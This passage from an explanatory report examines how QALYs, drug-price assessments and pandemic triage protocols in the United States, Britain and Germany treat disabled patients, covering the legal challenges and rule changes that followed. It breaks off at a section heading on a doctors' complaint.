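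Singer and his co-authors asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they were Michelle or Nina. They argued that self-interested people would want the heart to go to whoever would benefit most. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* shows the arithmetic for another pair of patients with the same totals, 20 and 38 QALYs. If Nina always gets the heart, someone with an even chance of being either woman can expect 0.5 × 38, or 19 QALYs. If a coin toss decides, she can expect 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38, or 14.5.

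Harris answered that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so people behind the veil would have no reason to think Nina's survival mattered more. He also objected that people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery, so their choice proves little. In his first answer, he seems to overlook that someone who doesn't know who she is can still prefer a better chance of a life she would like more.

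The problem with the argument is the figure of 0.50 for Michelle's life. If people with paraplegia rate their own lives at 0.9, Michelle would gain 36 QALYs rather than 20. Always choosing Nina still gives an expected 19 QALYs, but flipping a coin now gives 18.5. Always choosing Nina therefore denies Michelle any chance at all for a small gain of half a QALY. The argument also relies on a veil that someone born with paraplegia, like Taurek's southern islanders, was never behind.

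The other pair in the Pomona notes, Otto and Richard, have no disability, but Otto would live 20 years after a transplant and Richard would live 38. A defender of QALYs would see this as the same choice as the one between Michelle and Nina. Persad would treat the two choices differently in triage, because he would count Richard's extra years but would not give Michelle's years a lower weight. So one can accept that some patients gain more from treatment than others and still reject quality weights.

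Chappell argues in *Against "Saving Lives"* that Harris's objections rely on a confusing phrase, "saving lives". In Chappell's view, doctors can only extend lives, and some extensions are worth more than others. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all rescues must do equal good, but it doesn't settle whether a disability makes an extension worth less, or who should judge.

Harris also objected that maximising QALYs can move funds from dialysis for a few people to hip replacements for many, because hip replacements are cheap for the relief they bring. The veil may support this objection. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people behind a veil would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible, and dying for lack of dialysis is worse than living with a bad hip. But this rule doesn't help us choose between Michelle and Nina, because one of them dies either way.

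### From Oregon to the National Council on Disability

The dispute reached the US government through Oregon's plan for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon wanted to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments, and it ranked several hundred condition-treatment pairs by priority. Some of the quality-of-life ratings used in the ranking came from a telephone survey of residents. In 1992 the federal Department of Health and Human Services rejected the plan, saying that the ranking relied on the public's low opinion of life with a disability and so would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon dropped the survey ratings, and the next administration approved a revised plan in 1993.

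Campaigners still cite the decision, including the Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC) in *It is time to let go of the QALYs legacy of discrimination*. But it is a weaker precedent against QALYs than they suggest. Oregon had already abandoned a strict ranking by cost-effectiveness because it produced odd results, and its officials had reordered the list by hand. Federal officials objected to the survey ratings, which QALYs also use, but their decision did not settle whether an insurer may consider cost-effectiveness.

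In *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, called for a much broader ban. It asked Congress to prohibit QALYs in Medicaid and Medicare, and concluded that using them without discrimination was very difficult, "if not impossible". The Council based this on interviews, the arguments of bioethicists and the experience of patients in countries such as Britain, where health services had refused to pay for some drugs. It acknowledged that experts disagreed and that there was little public evidence of how much American insurers relied on QALYs. The refusals abroad are hard to interpret, since a health service may have turned down a drug because it gave the patients' years a low weight or because the price was too high.

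The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit body that assesses drug prices in the United States, responded on the day the report came out. ICER agreed that cost-effectiveness analysis should never be used to discriminate against disabled people. But it said that discarding quality-of-life measures would "reject patients' lived experience", because nobody could then tell whether a treatment had made patients' lives better. It also accused the Council of assuming that whatever price a monopoly manufacturer sets is fair.

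ICER is right that a measure of survival alone would miss most of what Karen gains. Its appeal to lived experience is only partly right, because patients fill in the questionnaires but other people usually set the weights for how good or bad each reported health state is. One could keep the questionnaires and change who sets the weights.

### Counting every added year the same

Giving disabled people's years a weight of 1 would equalise the two prices for the life-extending drug. It would also create a problem that *Improving value measurement in cost-effectiveness analysis* calls the "QALY trap". If ten years with paraplegia are worth as much as ten years without it, curing paraplegia adds no QALYs. With a single weight, we can't both value disabled people's lives equally and count treating the disability as a benefit.

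In 2018 ICER introduced a measure meant to avoid this, the equal value of life years gained (evLYG). It uses ordinary quality weights for the years a patient would have lived without the treatment. The extra years the treatment provides all get the same weight, whoever lives them. ICER sets that weight at the average for the general population, which ISPOR gives as 0.851 in a worked example. People often describe the weight as 1, the figure in an earlier version of the idea.

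The table shows both measures for a drug that adds ten years of life. In the last row, the drug also raises the patient's health during those years from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Patient's health during the ten added years | QALYs gained | evLYG |
|---|---|---|
| Full health (1.0) | 10 | 8.51 |
| Permanent disability (0.6) | 6 | 8.51 |
| Disability that the drug relieves (0.9) | 9 | 8.51 |

At $100,000 per year gained, the drug is now worth the same for the first two patients, $851,000 each. But the third patient's better health adds nothing to the drug's value, so a company whose drug prolongs life and relieves the disability could charge no more than one whose drug only prolongs life.

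Critics and defenders of the evLYG have sometimes misunderstood each other about whether it gives any value to better quality of life. The National Council on Disability's *Alternatives to QALY-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Determining the Value of Prescription Drugs* (2022) reports that one disability organisation said it does not, while a group of health economists said it does. The economists are right about the years a patient would have lived without treatment. PIPC's *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)* makes the more precise objection that the measure does not count quality gains during the years treatment adds.

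ICER has also kept the QALY alongside the newer measure. The *2026 Launch Price and Access Report* (2026) gives each drug a range of fair prices, from $100,000 per QALY to $150,000 per evLYG. Ignoring other costs, the range for the ten-year drug would be about $1,000,000 to $1,277,000 for the patient in full health and $600,000 to $1,277,000 for the patient with a permanent disability. The top of the range is the same for both, but if an insurer bargained towards the bottom, the quality weight would again affect the price.

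Health Years in Total, a method that researchers at the University of Washington proposed in 2019, handles the trap differently by adding life-years and quality gains instead of multiplying them. The first two patients in the table would then get equal credit for their ten years, and the third would get extra credit. But the method counts ten years in constant pain as equal to ten comfortable ones, and many patients would disagree. The Council notes that insurers would also need new price thresholds, because the old ones are based on QALYs.

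The Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness framework, or GRACE, keeps an adjusted form of the QALY but gives more weight to health improvements for people who are more severely ill or disabled. Another proposal drops the QALY and scores a disease by how much it shortens and worsens life beyond the ordinary effects of ageing. The efficiency frontier, which a German institute has adopted, compares a new drug only with existing drugs for the same condition. This is a use Harris accepted, since it doesn't involve comparing a year with paraplegia to a year without it. But the method can't be used to price the first drug for a disease or to divide a health service's budget between diseases.

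In 2019 the Council favoured multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a committee scores several kinds of benefit separately and then decides how much weight to give each one. This lets disabled people argue for benefits that the EQ-5D leaves out. But a committee could undervalue disabled lives when setting the weights as easily as a telephone survey could.

### What American law forbids

Section 1182 of the Social Security Act, added by the Affordable Care Act of 2010, bars Medicare from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. It also bars a federally established research institute from developing or using such a threshold. The ban extends to any similar measure "that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". When Medicare draws on the institute's research, it may compare how well treatments extend life, including differences due to age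 or disability, but it may not treat extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable than extending someone else's. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 has similar wording for Medicare's drug price negotiations.

Section 1182 doesn't cover Medicaid, but a 2024 rule partly fills the gap. The rule falls under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars recipients of HHS funds from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to get it. Refusing to cover the ten-year drug because it was valued at 6 instead of 10 would seem to be a clear violation. Valuing Karen's improvement at 10 and Lisa's at 2 would not seem to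 be one, because neither treatment extends life.

The evLYG also seems to pass, since it gives every patient's added years the same weight. Families USA (2024), a consumer group, read the proposed rule as prohibiting only measures that discount life extension, and asked HHS to say outright that the evLYG was allowed. But PIPC told a state legislature in March 2026 that a bill on reviewing drug prices should bar the evLYG along with the QALY, in line with federal law. *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), from the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), argues more narrowly that using QALYs is illegal even if an evLYG figure appears next to them. That objection applies to price ranges like ICER's, where one end is still based on QALYs.

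The rule's provision on value assessment survived a lawsuit in 2026. Seventeen states, led by Texas, had sued in September 2024. Those that remained in the case asked the court to strike down the whole rule, though their arguments concerned a different part, which covers caring for disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. HHS then changed its position and settled. Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists every provision they wanted the court to cancel, and the one on value assessment is not among them. According to DREDF, the judge granted the request on September 23, 2026, and dismissed the states' other claims but left the states free to sue again.

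Bills to go further have stalled. The House passed one by 211 to 208 in February 2024, as Ripon Advance's *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act* reported, but the Senate did not pass it. Republicans reintroduced it in June 2025 as the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would stop all federal health programmes, and state programmes with federal funding, from using prices based on QALYs. Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill was still in committee a year later. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

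Medicare could end up relying indirectly on QALY calculations that the law forbids it to make itself. A proposed "most favoured nation" policy would tie American drug prices to prices abroad, and Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) points out that some of those foreign prices depend on QALYs.

### Who pays for the argument

Drug companies have a lot to gain from weakening ICER's benchmarks. About two in three of 26 drugs that ICER reviewed between 2022 and 2025 launched at prices above its benchmark range. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues, 2026) criticises the standard method, using Duchenne muscular dystrophy as its example. Three of its five authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for that disease. When the House passed the 2024 bill, a leading Democrat called it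 a "Trojan horse" against the Biden administration's efforts to cut drug prices, according to Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against 'Similar Measures' Unlikely*.

Insurers, who would benefit from lower prices, help fund ICER. ICER (2023) reports that about 22% of its revenue comes from the health industry, roughly half of it from drug companies and half from insurers and drug-benefit managers. It says this money pays for a separate programme of policy meetings, not its assessments.

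Disability groups have their own reasons for opposing QALYs. The National Down Syndrome Society supports the 2025 bill. The Council's 2019 report came out of an agreement with DREDF, and two staff members of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network contributed to it. These interests don't change how QALYs are calculated. A Sarepta executive who profits from a higher drug price and a man with Duchenne can both point out that QALYs count the man's extra years for less.

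### Pricing a drug and choosing a patient

When an insurer uses QALYs to negotiate a price, a low weight doesn't have to harm a disabled patient. If the manufacturer of the ten-year drug cuts its price from $1,000,000 to $600,000, the patient gets her ten years and the insurer has $400,000 left for other care. She loses out only if the manufacturer refuses and the insurer won't pay the difference. In 2018, for example, CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for employers and insurers, offered its clients a plan that excluded some new drugs costing more than $100,000 per QALY, so a patient could lose coverage for a drug if its manufacturer didn't lower the price.

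Insurers have good reason to measure quality of life when setting prices, because otherwise they can't tell a drug that relieves a disability from one that does nothing for it. They have a much weaker reason to discount added years for disability. An insurer could value everyone's extra years equally and still pay more for treatments that improve quality of life, which the Health Years in Total measure is meant to allow.

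The defence of QALYs as protection against high drug prices doesn't apply when a hospital has one heart or one ventilator to allocate, because there is no price to negotiate. Michelle's weight of 0.50 means that Nina gets the heart. The hospital is also judging Michelle in particular by an average of what other people imagine paraplegia is like. Someone who defends QALYs because they keep drug prices down needs another argument, something like the one from the veil of ignorance, to justify letting her die.

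## What did disability complaints change in pandemic triage plans?

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them short of ventilators, so states and hospitals wrote or revived protocols for choosing among patients. Disability organisations considered many of these protocols illegal and complained to the Office for Civil Rights at HHS, the federal health department. Over the next 14 months, several states changed their plans.

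### How a protocol ranked patients

Many hospitals based their triage plans on a model policy that the University of Pittsburgh made freely available. According to Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, hundreds of hospitals had adopted it or were doing so. The North Carolina Healthcare Association's *Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources in a Pandemic* (2020) adapts it. The 3 April version of the Pittsburgh policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), applied only if patients were about to overwhelm intensive care and a regional authority had declared an emergency. A triage officer ranked the patients so that doctors would not have to choose between their own patients.

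Some plans began by excluding patients with certain conditions. Under the State of Alabama's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010), hospitals would refuse ventilators to people with any condition on a long list, including metastatic cancer, advanced neuromuscular disease and kidney failure that required dialysis. The Pittsburgh policy excluded no one who would normally qualify for intensive care. Its stated reasons were that exclusions could make the public think some groups were "not worth saving", and that they were unnecessary because a hospital could score everyone and treat as many people as it had room for.

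The triage officer then worked out each patient's SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 points each. A higher total means a higher risk of death. The Pittsburgh policy converted a SOFA score below 6 into 1 priority point, 6 to 8 into 2 points, 9 to 11 into 3, and 12 or more into 4. Patients who would probably die within five years even if they recovered got 2 extra points, and those who would probably die within one year got 4. Patients with the fewest priority points came first.

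Adding these points could produce odd results. Suppose a woman has a SOFA score of 5 but probably has less than a year to live because of another illness. She gets 1 point for her SOFA score and 4 for the illness, for a total of 5. A man with a SOFA score of 14 and no other illness gets 4 points, so he gets priority, although he is much more likely to die on the ventilator.

With only eight possible totals, many patients would tie. Ties went to the patient in the younger age band (12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75 or over 75). Workers vital to the emergency response could also get priority, and a lottery settled any remaining ties. A hospital could instead sort patients into three colour-coded groups, with everyone who had 1 to 3 points in the top group. Within each group, age band came before the exact number of points, so a 40-year-old with 3 points would go ahead of a 41-year-old with 1 point,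 who had a better chance of survival.

Patients could also lose a ventilator after getting one. The triage team would reassess everyone in intensive care and withdraw treatment from patients who were getting substantially worse while others waited. Patients and families could appeal the first decision only by arguing that the team had made a mistake in the score or the tie-breaker.

### How a stable disability raises the score

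SOFA compares a patient's organ function with that of a healthy person, not with the patient's own function before the illness, so it can count a lifelong disability as a sign of acute illness.

SOFA's nervous system points are based on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully alert person usually scores 15. Suppose a woman with cerebral palsy has never spoken. When she is well, she opens her eyes normally (4), gives no verbal response (1) and moves when asked (6), so she scores 11. Doctors would class a head injury with that score as moderate, and a score of 11 adds 2 points on SOFA. If she catches COVID-19 and the infection adds another 5, her SOFA score is 7. Under the Pittsburgh policy she gets 2 priority points, while a man who is just as ill but can speak has a SOFA score of 5 and gets 1.

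The effect can be larger for someone on long-term dialysis. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and a level above 5 mg/dL adds 4 SOFA points. With the same infection, this patient could have a SOFA score of 9 and get 3 priority points. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White, 2020) set out an earlier version of the policy on 21 March. That version would have counted kidney failure twice, because it also added 2 points for life-shortening conditions, including end-stage kidney disease and moderate dementia. By 3 April the university had dropped the list of conditions after consulting disability and rehabilitation experts, because triage teams might have applied it without looking at the individual patient.

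Similar problems can affect every part of SOFA. The table combines the scale in Alabama's 2010 criteria with examples from the Center for Public Representation's *Evaluation Framework for Crisis Standard of Care Plans* (2020), which several disability organisations wrote with Bagenstos.

| Organ system | What SOFA measures | 0 points | 4 points | A stable condition that can add points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
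| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | Above 400 | Below 100 | Weak breathing after polio |
| Blood clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | Above 150 | Below 20 | Rheumatoid arthritis |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | Above 12 | Sickle cell anaemia |
| Circulation | Blood pressure | Normal | Needs high doses of drugs | Quadriplegia |
| Nervous system | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | Below 6 | Speech disability |
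| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | Above 5 | Polycystic kidney disease |

### The complaints against five states

The Center for Public Representation's *COVID-19 Medical Rationing* lists the complaints, beginning with one against Washington State on 23 March 2020. The complaints relied mainly on Section 504, the Americans with Disabilities Act and a similar provision of the Affordable Care Act. On 28 March the Office for Civil Rights reminded states that these laws still applied in an emergency. It warned against denying care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgements about a disabled person's worth.

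The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* records that two disability organisations had complained about Alabama on 24 March. The state's 2010 criteria called people with "severe or profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". The same passage acknowledged that people with intellectual disabilities now lived into their sixties on average, so the exclusion is hard to defend as a prediction of who would die. The Center for Public Representation saw it as a hidden judgement about quality of life, because there was no evidence that intellectual disability affected survival. The criteria also suggested that hospitals might restrict ventilators by age in a severe enough shortage.

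Alabama had already published new guidelines in February 2020, but some state websites still carried the old criteria, and it was unclear whether hospitals might use them. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that the state agreed to take the old criteria down and announce that they were not in effect. It also promised not to single out disabilities or use age cut-offs in future guidelines. The Office for Civil Rights closed the case on 8 April without a finding of liability.

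Pennsylvania's draft plan listed specific impairments that would lower a patient's priority. Disability Rights Pennsylvania and other advocates complained on 3 April that this list replaced individual assessment. The group's legal director, Kelly Darr, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that estimates of life expectancy were "the product of bias". According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), the state removed the list, required individual assessments based on objective medical evidence and ruled out judgements about quality of life. The office closed this case too without a finding of liability. The original plan had aimed to save the most life-years, and the revised plan still counted life expectancy, though the Center for Public Representation notes that the settlement limited this to conditions likely to cause death within five years.

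Tennessee went further in June. The complaint alleged that its plan would disqualify people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury, dementia and other disabilities from using ventilators in a shortage. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) reports that the state removed the exclusions and told hospitals to consider only the risk of imminent death, not long-term life expectancy. The state also adjusted the scoring tool for disabled patients and barred hospitals from giving lower priority to people whose age or disability meant they needed more resources or time. Hospitals could not take a ventilator that a patient used in daily life and had brought from home. JD Supra reports advocates' concern that some people who depended on ventilators were avoiding hospital because they feared losing them.

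Utah's earlier plan excluded people over 90, according to KSL's *Could COVID-19 force Utah hospitals to prioritize care?*. The complaint challenged the plan's exclusion of people with cystic fibrosis, dementia and other disabilities who needed help with daily living. In August the state made much the same changes as Tennessee and prohibited hospitals from pressing patients to give up life support, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). It kept age as a tie-breaker until November. Under the State of Utah's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (2020), hospitals now break ties by choosing the patient who is declining more slowly, then by a further judgement of short-term survival, and finally by lottery. Pregnancy is the one personal characteristic that still counts. Hospitals may continue intensive care for a pregnant patient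 whose score would otherwise rule it out, because she "may represent two lives".

The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* explains that, under the federal position, doctors could sometimes consider age as a clinical factor when assessing a patient, but a plan could not name it as a reason for lower priority, "even if one factor among many". Doctors could therefore still use age as evidence about survival without giving it a direct weight.

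In Arizona, advocates complained in July 2020 that disabled people could rank lower because doctors wrongly expected them to die sooner. The state's revised plan, which the office announced in May 2021, based treatment decisions only on short-term survival and required hospitals to adjust scores for prior conditions, according to the Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). It also barred hospitals from excluding patients by diagnosis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint* reports that, according to the state's health director, hospitals were allowed to use the original standards during the summer 2020 surge but none did. If so, the original standards harmed no patients in Arizona that summer, and nobody can measure what the revised ones would have changed.

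None of these complaints led to a ruling. The office closed the first four by agreement, without a finding of liability, and described its work with Arizona as "technical assistance". In the Utah announcement, HHS said that its early resolution process was voluntary and settled disputes "without determining legal liability". But the advocacy group DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020) calls the Tennessee settlement a national precedent and quotes an advocate who says it makes clear that policies common in many states are illegal. The settlement did show other states what would satisfy the office. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021) counted Arizona's as the tenth such deal over disability in the pandemic, though some of the others concerned hospital visitors. But the office had accepted Pennsylvania's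 five-year test only ten weeks before Tennessee gave up a one-year test. A hospital that still used a one-year test could reasonably argue that nobody had found it unlawful.

### Reasonable modification

American disability law requires organisations to make "reasonable modifications" to their rules when a disabled person needs them for an equal opportunity to benefit. In triage, this means adjusting a score that a disability has raised for reasons unrelated to short-term survival. The Center for Public Representation suggests two methods. A hospital can leave out points for a pre-existing condition unless objective evidence shows that it lowers the chance of surviving the present illness, or it can keep the score and raise the thresholds for that patient.

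Modifying a patient's score can determine whether they get an intensive care bed. Utah's plan uses a simplified version of SOFA and initially directs patients who score above 11 away from intensive care. If the woman who has never spoken has 10 points from COVID-19 and 2 from her speech disability, her unmodified score of 12 makes her ineligible. Removing the 2 points for her disability lowers her score to 10, so she remains eligible.

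The calculation is harder if the infection also affects her brain. Suppose she arrives drowsy and opens her eyes only when someone speaks to her. Her coma score falls from 11 to 10, which still adds 2 SOFA points. If the doctors subtract her usual 2 points, she gets none, and the score doesn't reflect her drowsiness. If they instead give her full marks for speech, her coma score is 14 and she gets 1 SOFA point. But full marks are correct only if she isn't confused, and the doctors may need someone who knows how she communicates to help them judge that. This is one reason advocates also wanted hospitals to relax their visitor bans for disabled patients.

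If dialysis patients are more likely to die of COVID-19 than other people who are equally ill, some of their 4 extra points reflect a real risk, and removing them all would overstate their chances of survival. Utah's guidelines explain why a coma score may need adjusting but do not say how many points to remove for each condition, so the triage officer has to decide. That brings back some of the discretion that a points system was meant to limit. Still, leaving the score alone would mean knowingly using a wrong estimate for patients like the woman who doesn't speak.

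Some plans also change the time allowed for recovery. Massachusetts and Delaware let hospitals extend a patient's trial on a ventilator if a disability slows recovery. In a severe shortage, fewer people might survive as a result, since a ventilator that one patient needs for 20 days might have served two patients for 10 days each. The ban on counting resource use against disabled patients therefore gives up some efficiency for equal access, as Hellman and Nicholson recommend. Utah still lets hospitals reconsider patients after 48 hours and withdraw treatment from those with the highest or fastest-rising scores, so slow recovery can make a patient more likely to lose treatment unless the hospital adjusts the assessment.

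### Britain's frailty scale

NICE, the British guideline body, had a similar dispute and changed its advice within days. In its first guideline on critical care during the pandemic, the *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020), NICE asked hospitals to assess every adult for frailty on admission, regardless of age or COVID-19 status. They were to use the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and depends partly on how much help a person needs with daily life. NICE's flowchart classed patients who scored 5 or more as "more frail". Doctors would then consider these patients' other illnesses before deciding whether critical care was appropriate.

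A healthy young man with a learning disability might score 5 or more on the scale because he needs help with money, shopping and transport. Irene Tuffrey-Wijne, a professor of intellectual disability and palliative care, told RCNi, a nursing publisher, that needing such help does not mean a person cannot recover from a virus. On 23 March the National Autistic Society emailed the director of NICE's guidelines centre. The email, *Important clarification re: rapid guideline on critical care* (2020), raised concerns about applying the scale to "all adults".

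Two days later NICE advised hospitals not to use the scale for younger people, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and said doctors should assess these patients individually. The revised flowchart, which appears in Hempsons' *Coronavirus and Critical Care* (2020), limits the scale to people over 65 without such disabilities. NICE (2020) clarified the advice again on 31 March.

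NICE's solution was simpler than modifying a score, because nobody had to work out how many points a disability had added. It also kept the scale for the people it suits best. When an older person begins to need help, their health is often declining, whereas someone with cerebral palsy may have needed the same help since childhood. However, doctors have no standard measure for the exempted patients and must rely more on their own judgement.

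### How far ahead should doctors look?

By May 2021, Tennessee, Utah and Arizona had stopped excluding people by diagnosis or ranking them by long-term life expectancy. Federal officials had also told hospitals not to judge patients by their quality of life. The main remaining criterion was short-term survival, which doctors had to assess individually for each patient.

Clinicians and disability advocates both accepted short-term survival as a criterion. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) argues that treating the patients most likely to survive saves more lives. It adds that people have claims on society to protect them from early death, and that society should meet as many of these claims as it can. The Center for Public Representation calls short-term survival a valid requirement for treatment, provided that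 doctors assess the individual patient rather than rely on the diagnosis.

They disagreed about whether triage should consider survival after the patient leaves hospital. In 2020 the Pittsburgh policy called survival to discharge a "thin conception" of doing the most good, and cited the American rules for allocating lungs as a precedent. The advocates shared Bagenstos's doubts about hurried forecasts of lifespan. They added that new treatments can make old forecasts obsolete, that many disabled people live decades longer than doctors predicted, and that even forecasts of death within a year are often wrong.

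This is a good argument against assigning points by guesswork, but it is weaker for a patient in the last weeks of an incurable cancer. The advocates partly allowed for such cases. If a plan did score prognosis beyond the emergency, they wanted doctors to estimate cautiously and add no points when the prognosis was uncertain.

The 2021 Pittsburgh policy dropped long-term life expectancy on the grounds that counting it would unfairly disadvantage people whose lives were shorter because of disability or social inequality. This objection would apply even if forecasts were perfectly accurate. The policy also recommended considering alternatives to SOFA, partly because of evidence that it overestimated Black patients' risk of death.

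The policy still used personal characteristics. It proposed better scores for people from the poorest neighbourhoods and used age to choose between patients with similar scores. It included the argument that favouring younger patients would help people with conditions such as Down syndrome or cystic fibrosis, who tend to die younger. Using age this way would favour a 30-year-old with cystic fibrosis over a 70-year-old with a similar score, but it would give them no advantage over another 30-year-old.

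The policy also continued to give lower priority to patients likely to die within a year. Other things being equal, a patient with three years to live now has the same priority as one with thirty, while a patient with eleven months ranks below both. Under Tennessee's rule, which resembles the one Germany later wrote into law, all three would rank equally.

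## What happened when Germany banned such weighing by law?

Germany went further than the American settlements by putting its triage rule in a statute. The Federal Constitutional Court ordered lawmakers to act in 2021, and Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act took effect in December 2022. It allowed doctors to choose between intensive care patients in a pandemic shortage only by their chance of short-term survival. The same court struck the section down in 2025.

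### The order of 2021

In 2020, nine people asked the court to make parliament protect them if hospitals ran short of intensive care. Most had severe disabilities and needed help in daily life. Because Germany had no law on triage, many doctors looked to recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine. DIVI ranked patients by their chance of surviving with treatment, and it counted frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of a poor chance. The complainants feared that doctors would mistake their disabilities for frailty or serious illness.

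In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the judges ruled for eight of the nine complainants. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, prohibits disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The judges held that the state must also protect disabled people from discrimination by others, including private hospitals. Parliament can usually decide how much protection to provide, but it must act when people's lives are at risk and they can't protect themselves. It had passed pandemic rules on vaccination and testing that took disabled people into account, but none on triage.

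The court found a risk of discrimination, based mostly on statements from medical and welfare organisations, but did not find that any doctor had discriminated. The German Medical Association told the judges that intensive care decisions could involve "subjective elements". Others said that hospital staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life and work under time pressure, usually without training in disabled patients' needs. DIVI's recommendations prohibited giving patients lower priority because of a disability. But the judges worried that doctors might still treat a disability as an illness that lowers the chance of survival, or rate people as frail because they need daily help, which was also the problem with the frailty scale in Britain.

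The judges accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion, saying that estimating it involves no judgement about what a life is worth. They rejected long-term survival because people whose disabilities shorten their lives, or whose doctors wrongly assume so, would regularly lose out, and because hospitals would be maximising years of life instead of trying to save the patient. Human dignity forbids weighing "life against life", a principle that also matters for Germany's rules on automated cars. But the court held that lawmakers could still set criteria for scarce treatment, and could also require joint decisions, written records or better training.

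Legal scholars disagreed about what the order required. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, argued that parliament had to pass a general triage law, because a rule about disability would make sense only as part of one. Huster (2021), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, replied that the court had only permitted such a law. He also thought the medical associations had really won, since the court had approved the criterion that disability groups had criticised them for using. Some complainants told reporters that only random selection was now lawful, which Huster considered plainly wrong.

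### Section 5c, clause by clause

Parliament regulated both the criteria and the procedure. Section 5c applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage. It then covered everyone who needed the scarce treatment, so a car crash victim and a COVID-19 patient would compete for a bed under the same rule.

Section 5c required doctors to decide solely by each patient's current and short-term probability of survival. They would therefore have to give the single ventilator to the 70-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, who has a 60% chance of leaving hospital alive, rather than to the 35-year-old man, who has a 50% chance but more years ahead of him.

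The section also listed criteria that doctors could not consider, including disability, age, frailty, remaining life expectancy and quality of life, and described them as not affecting short-term survival. Many disabilities don't affect it, but age often does, and older people were much more likely to die of COVID-19. The clause was therefore ambiguous. If it banned these characteristics only where they were irrelevant to short-term survival, doctors could take the woman's age into account and arrive at 60%. If it banned them altogether, doctors would have to estimate her chance at 70%, the same as for a 35-year-old with the same lungs. The first reading is a no-weighting rule, while the second also requires doctors to ignore age even when that makes their forecast less accurate. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a summary by its law library, describes the clause simply as telling medical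 workers not to consider these characteristics.

Other illnesses could count only if they were severe enough, alone or in combination, to reduce the patient's short-term chance of survival considerably. This test is close to the one in DIVI's recommendations, which the court had found acceptable in itself but too easy to misread. Section 5c gave no figure for "considerably", but a heart condition that cut someone's chance from 60% to 30% would count, while a well-controlled one that cut it to 58% presumably would not.

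Two specialists with several years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. If they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided. Hospitals also had to document their decisions and report that they were carrying out triage. The second opinion guarded against one doctor's prejudice, but it would help less if both doctors had learned the same mistaken beliefs about disability.

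The most disputed clause of section 5c prohibited what Germans call ex-post triage, taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. The Pittsburgh policy and Utah's guidelines allow this in some cases. Suppose a man on a ventilator has a 10% chance of survival when a woman with an 80% chance arrives, and no other ventilator is free. Under the clause, he would keep it and she would probably die. Doctors could still stop his treatment if it no longer made medical sense for him, but not simply because she had a better chance.

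The ban protects patients who recover slowly, including some who do so because of a disability. Without it, a disabled patient would have to fear losing the ventilator each time a healthier person came in. But the ban also makes the order of arrival very important, so a disabled patient who arrives late can go without a ventilator while someone with a much worse chance of survival keeps one. It might also make doctors reluctant to give the last ventilator to a patient with a poor prognosis, because they could not take it back.

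### The doctors' complaint

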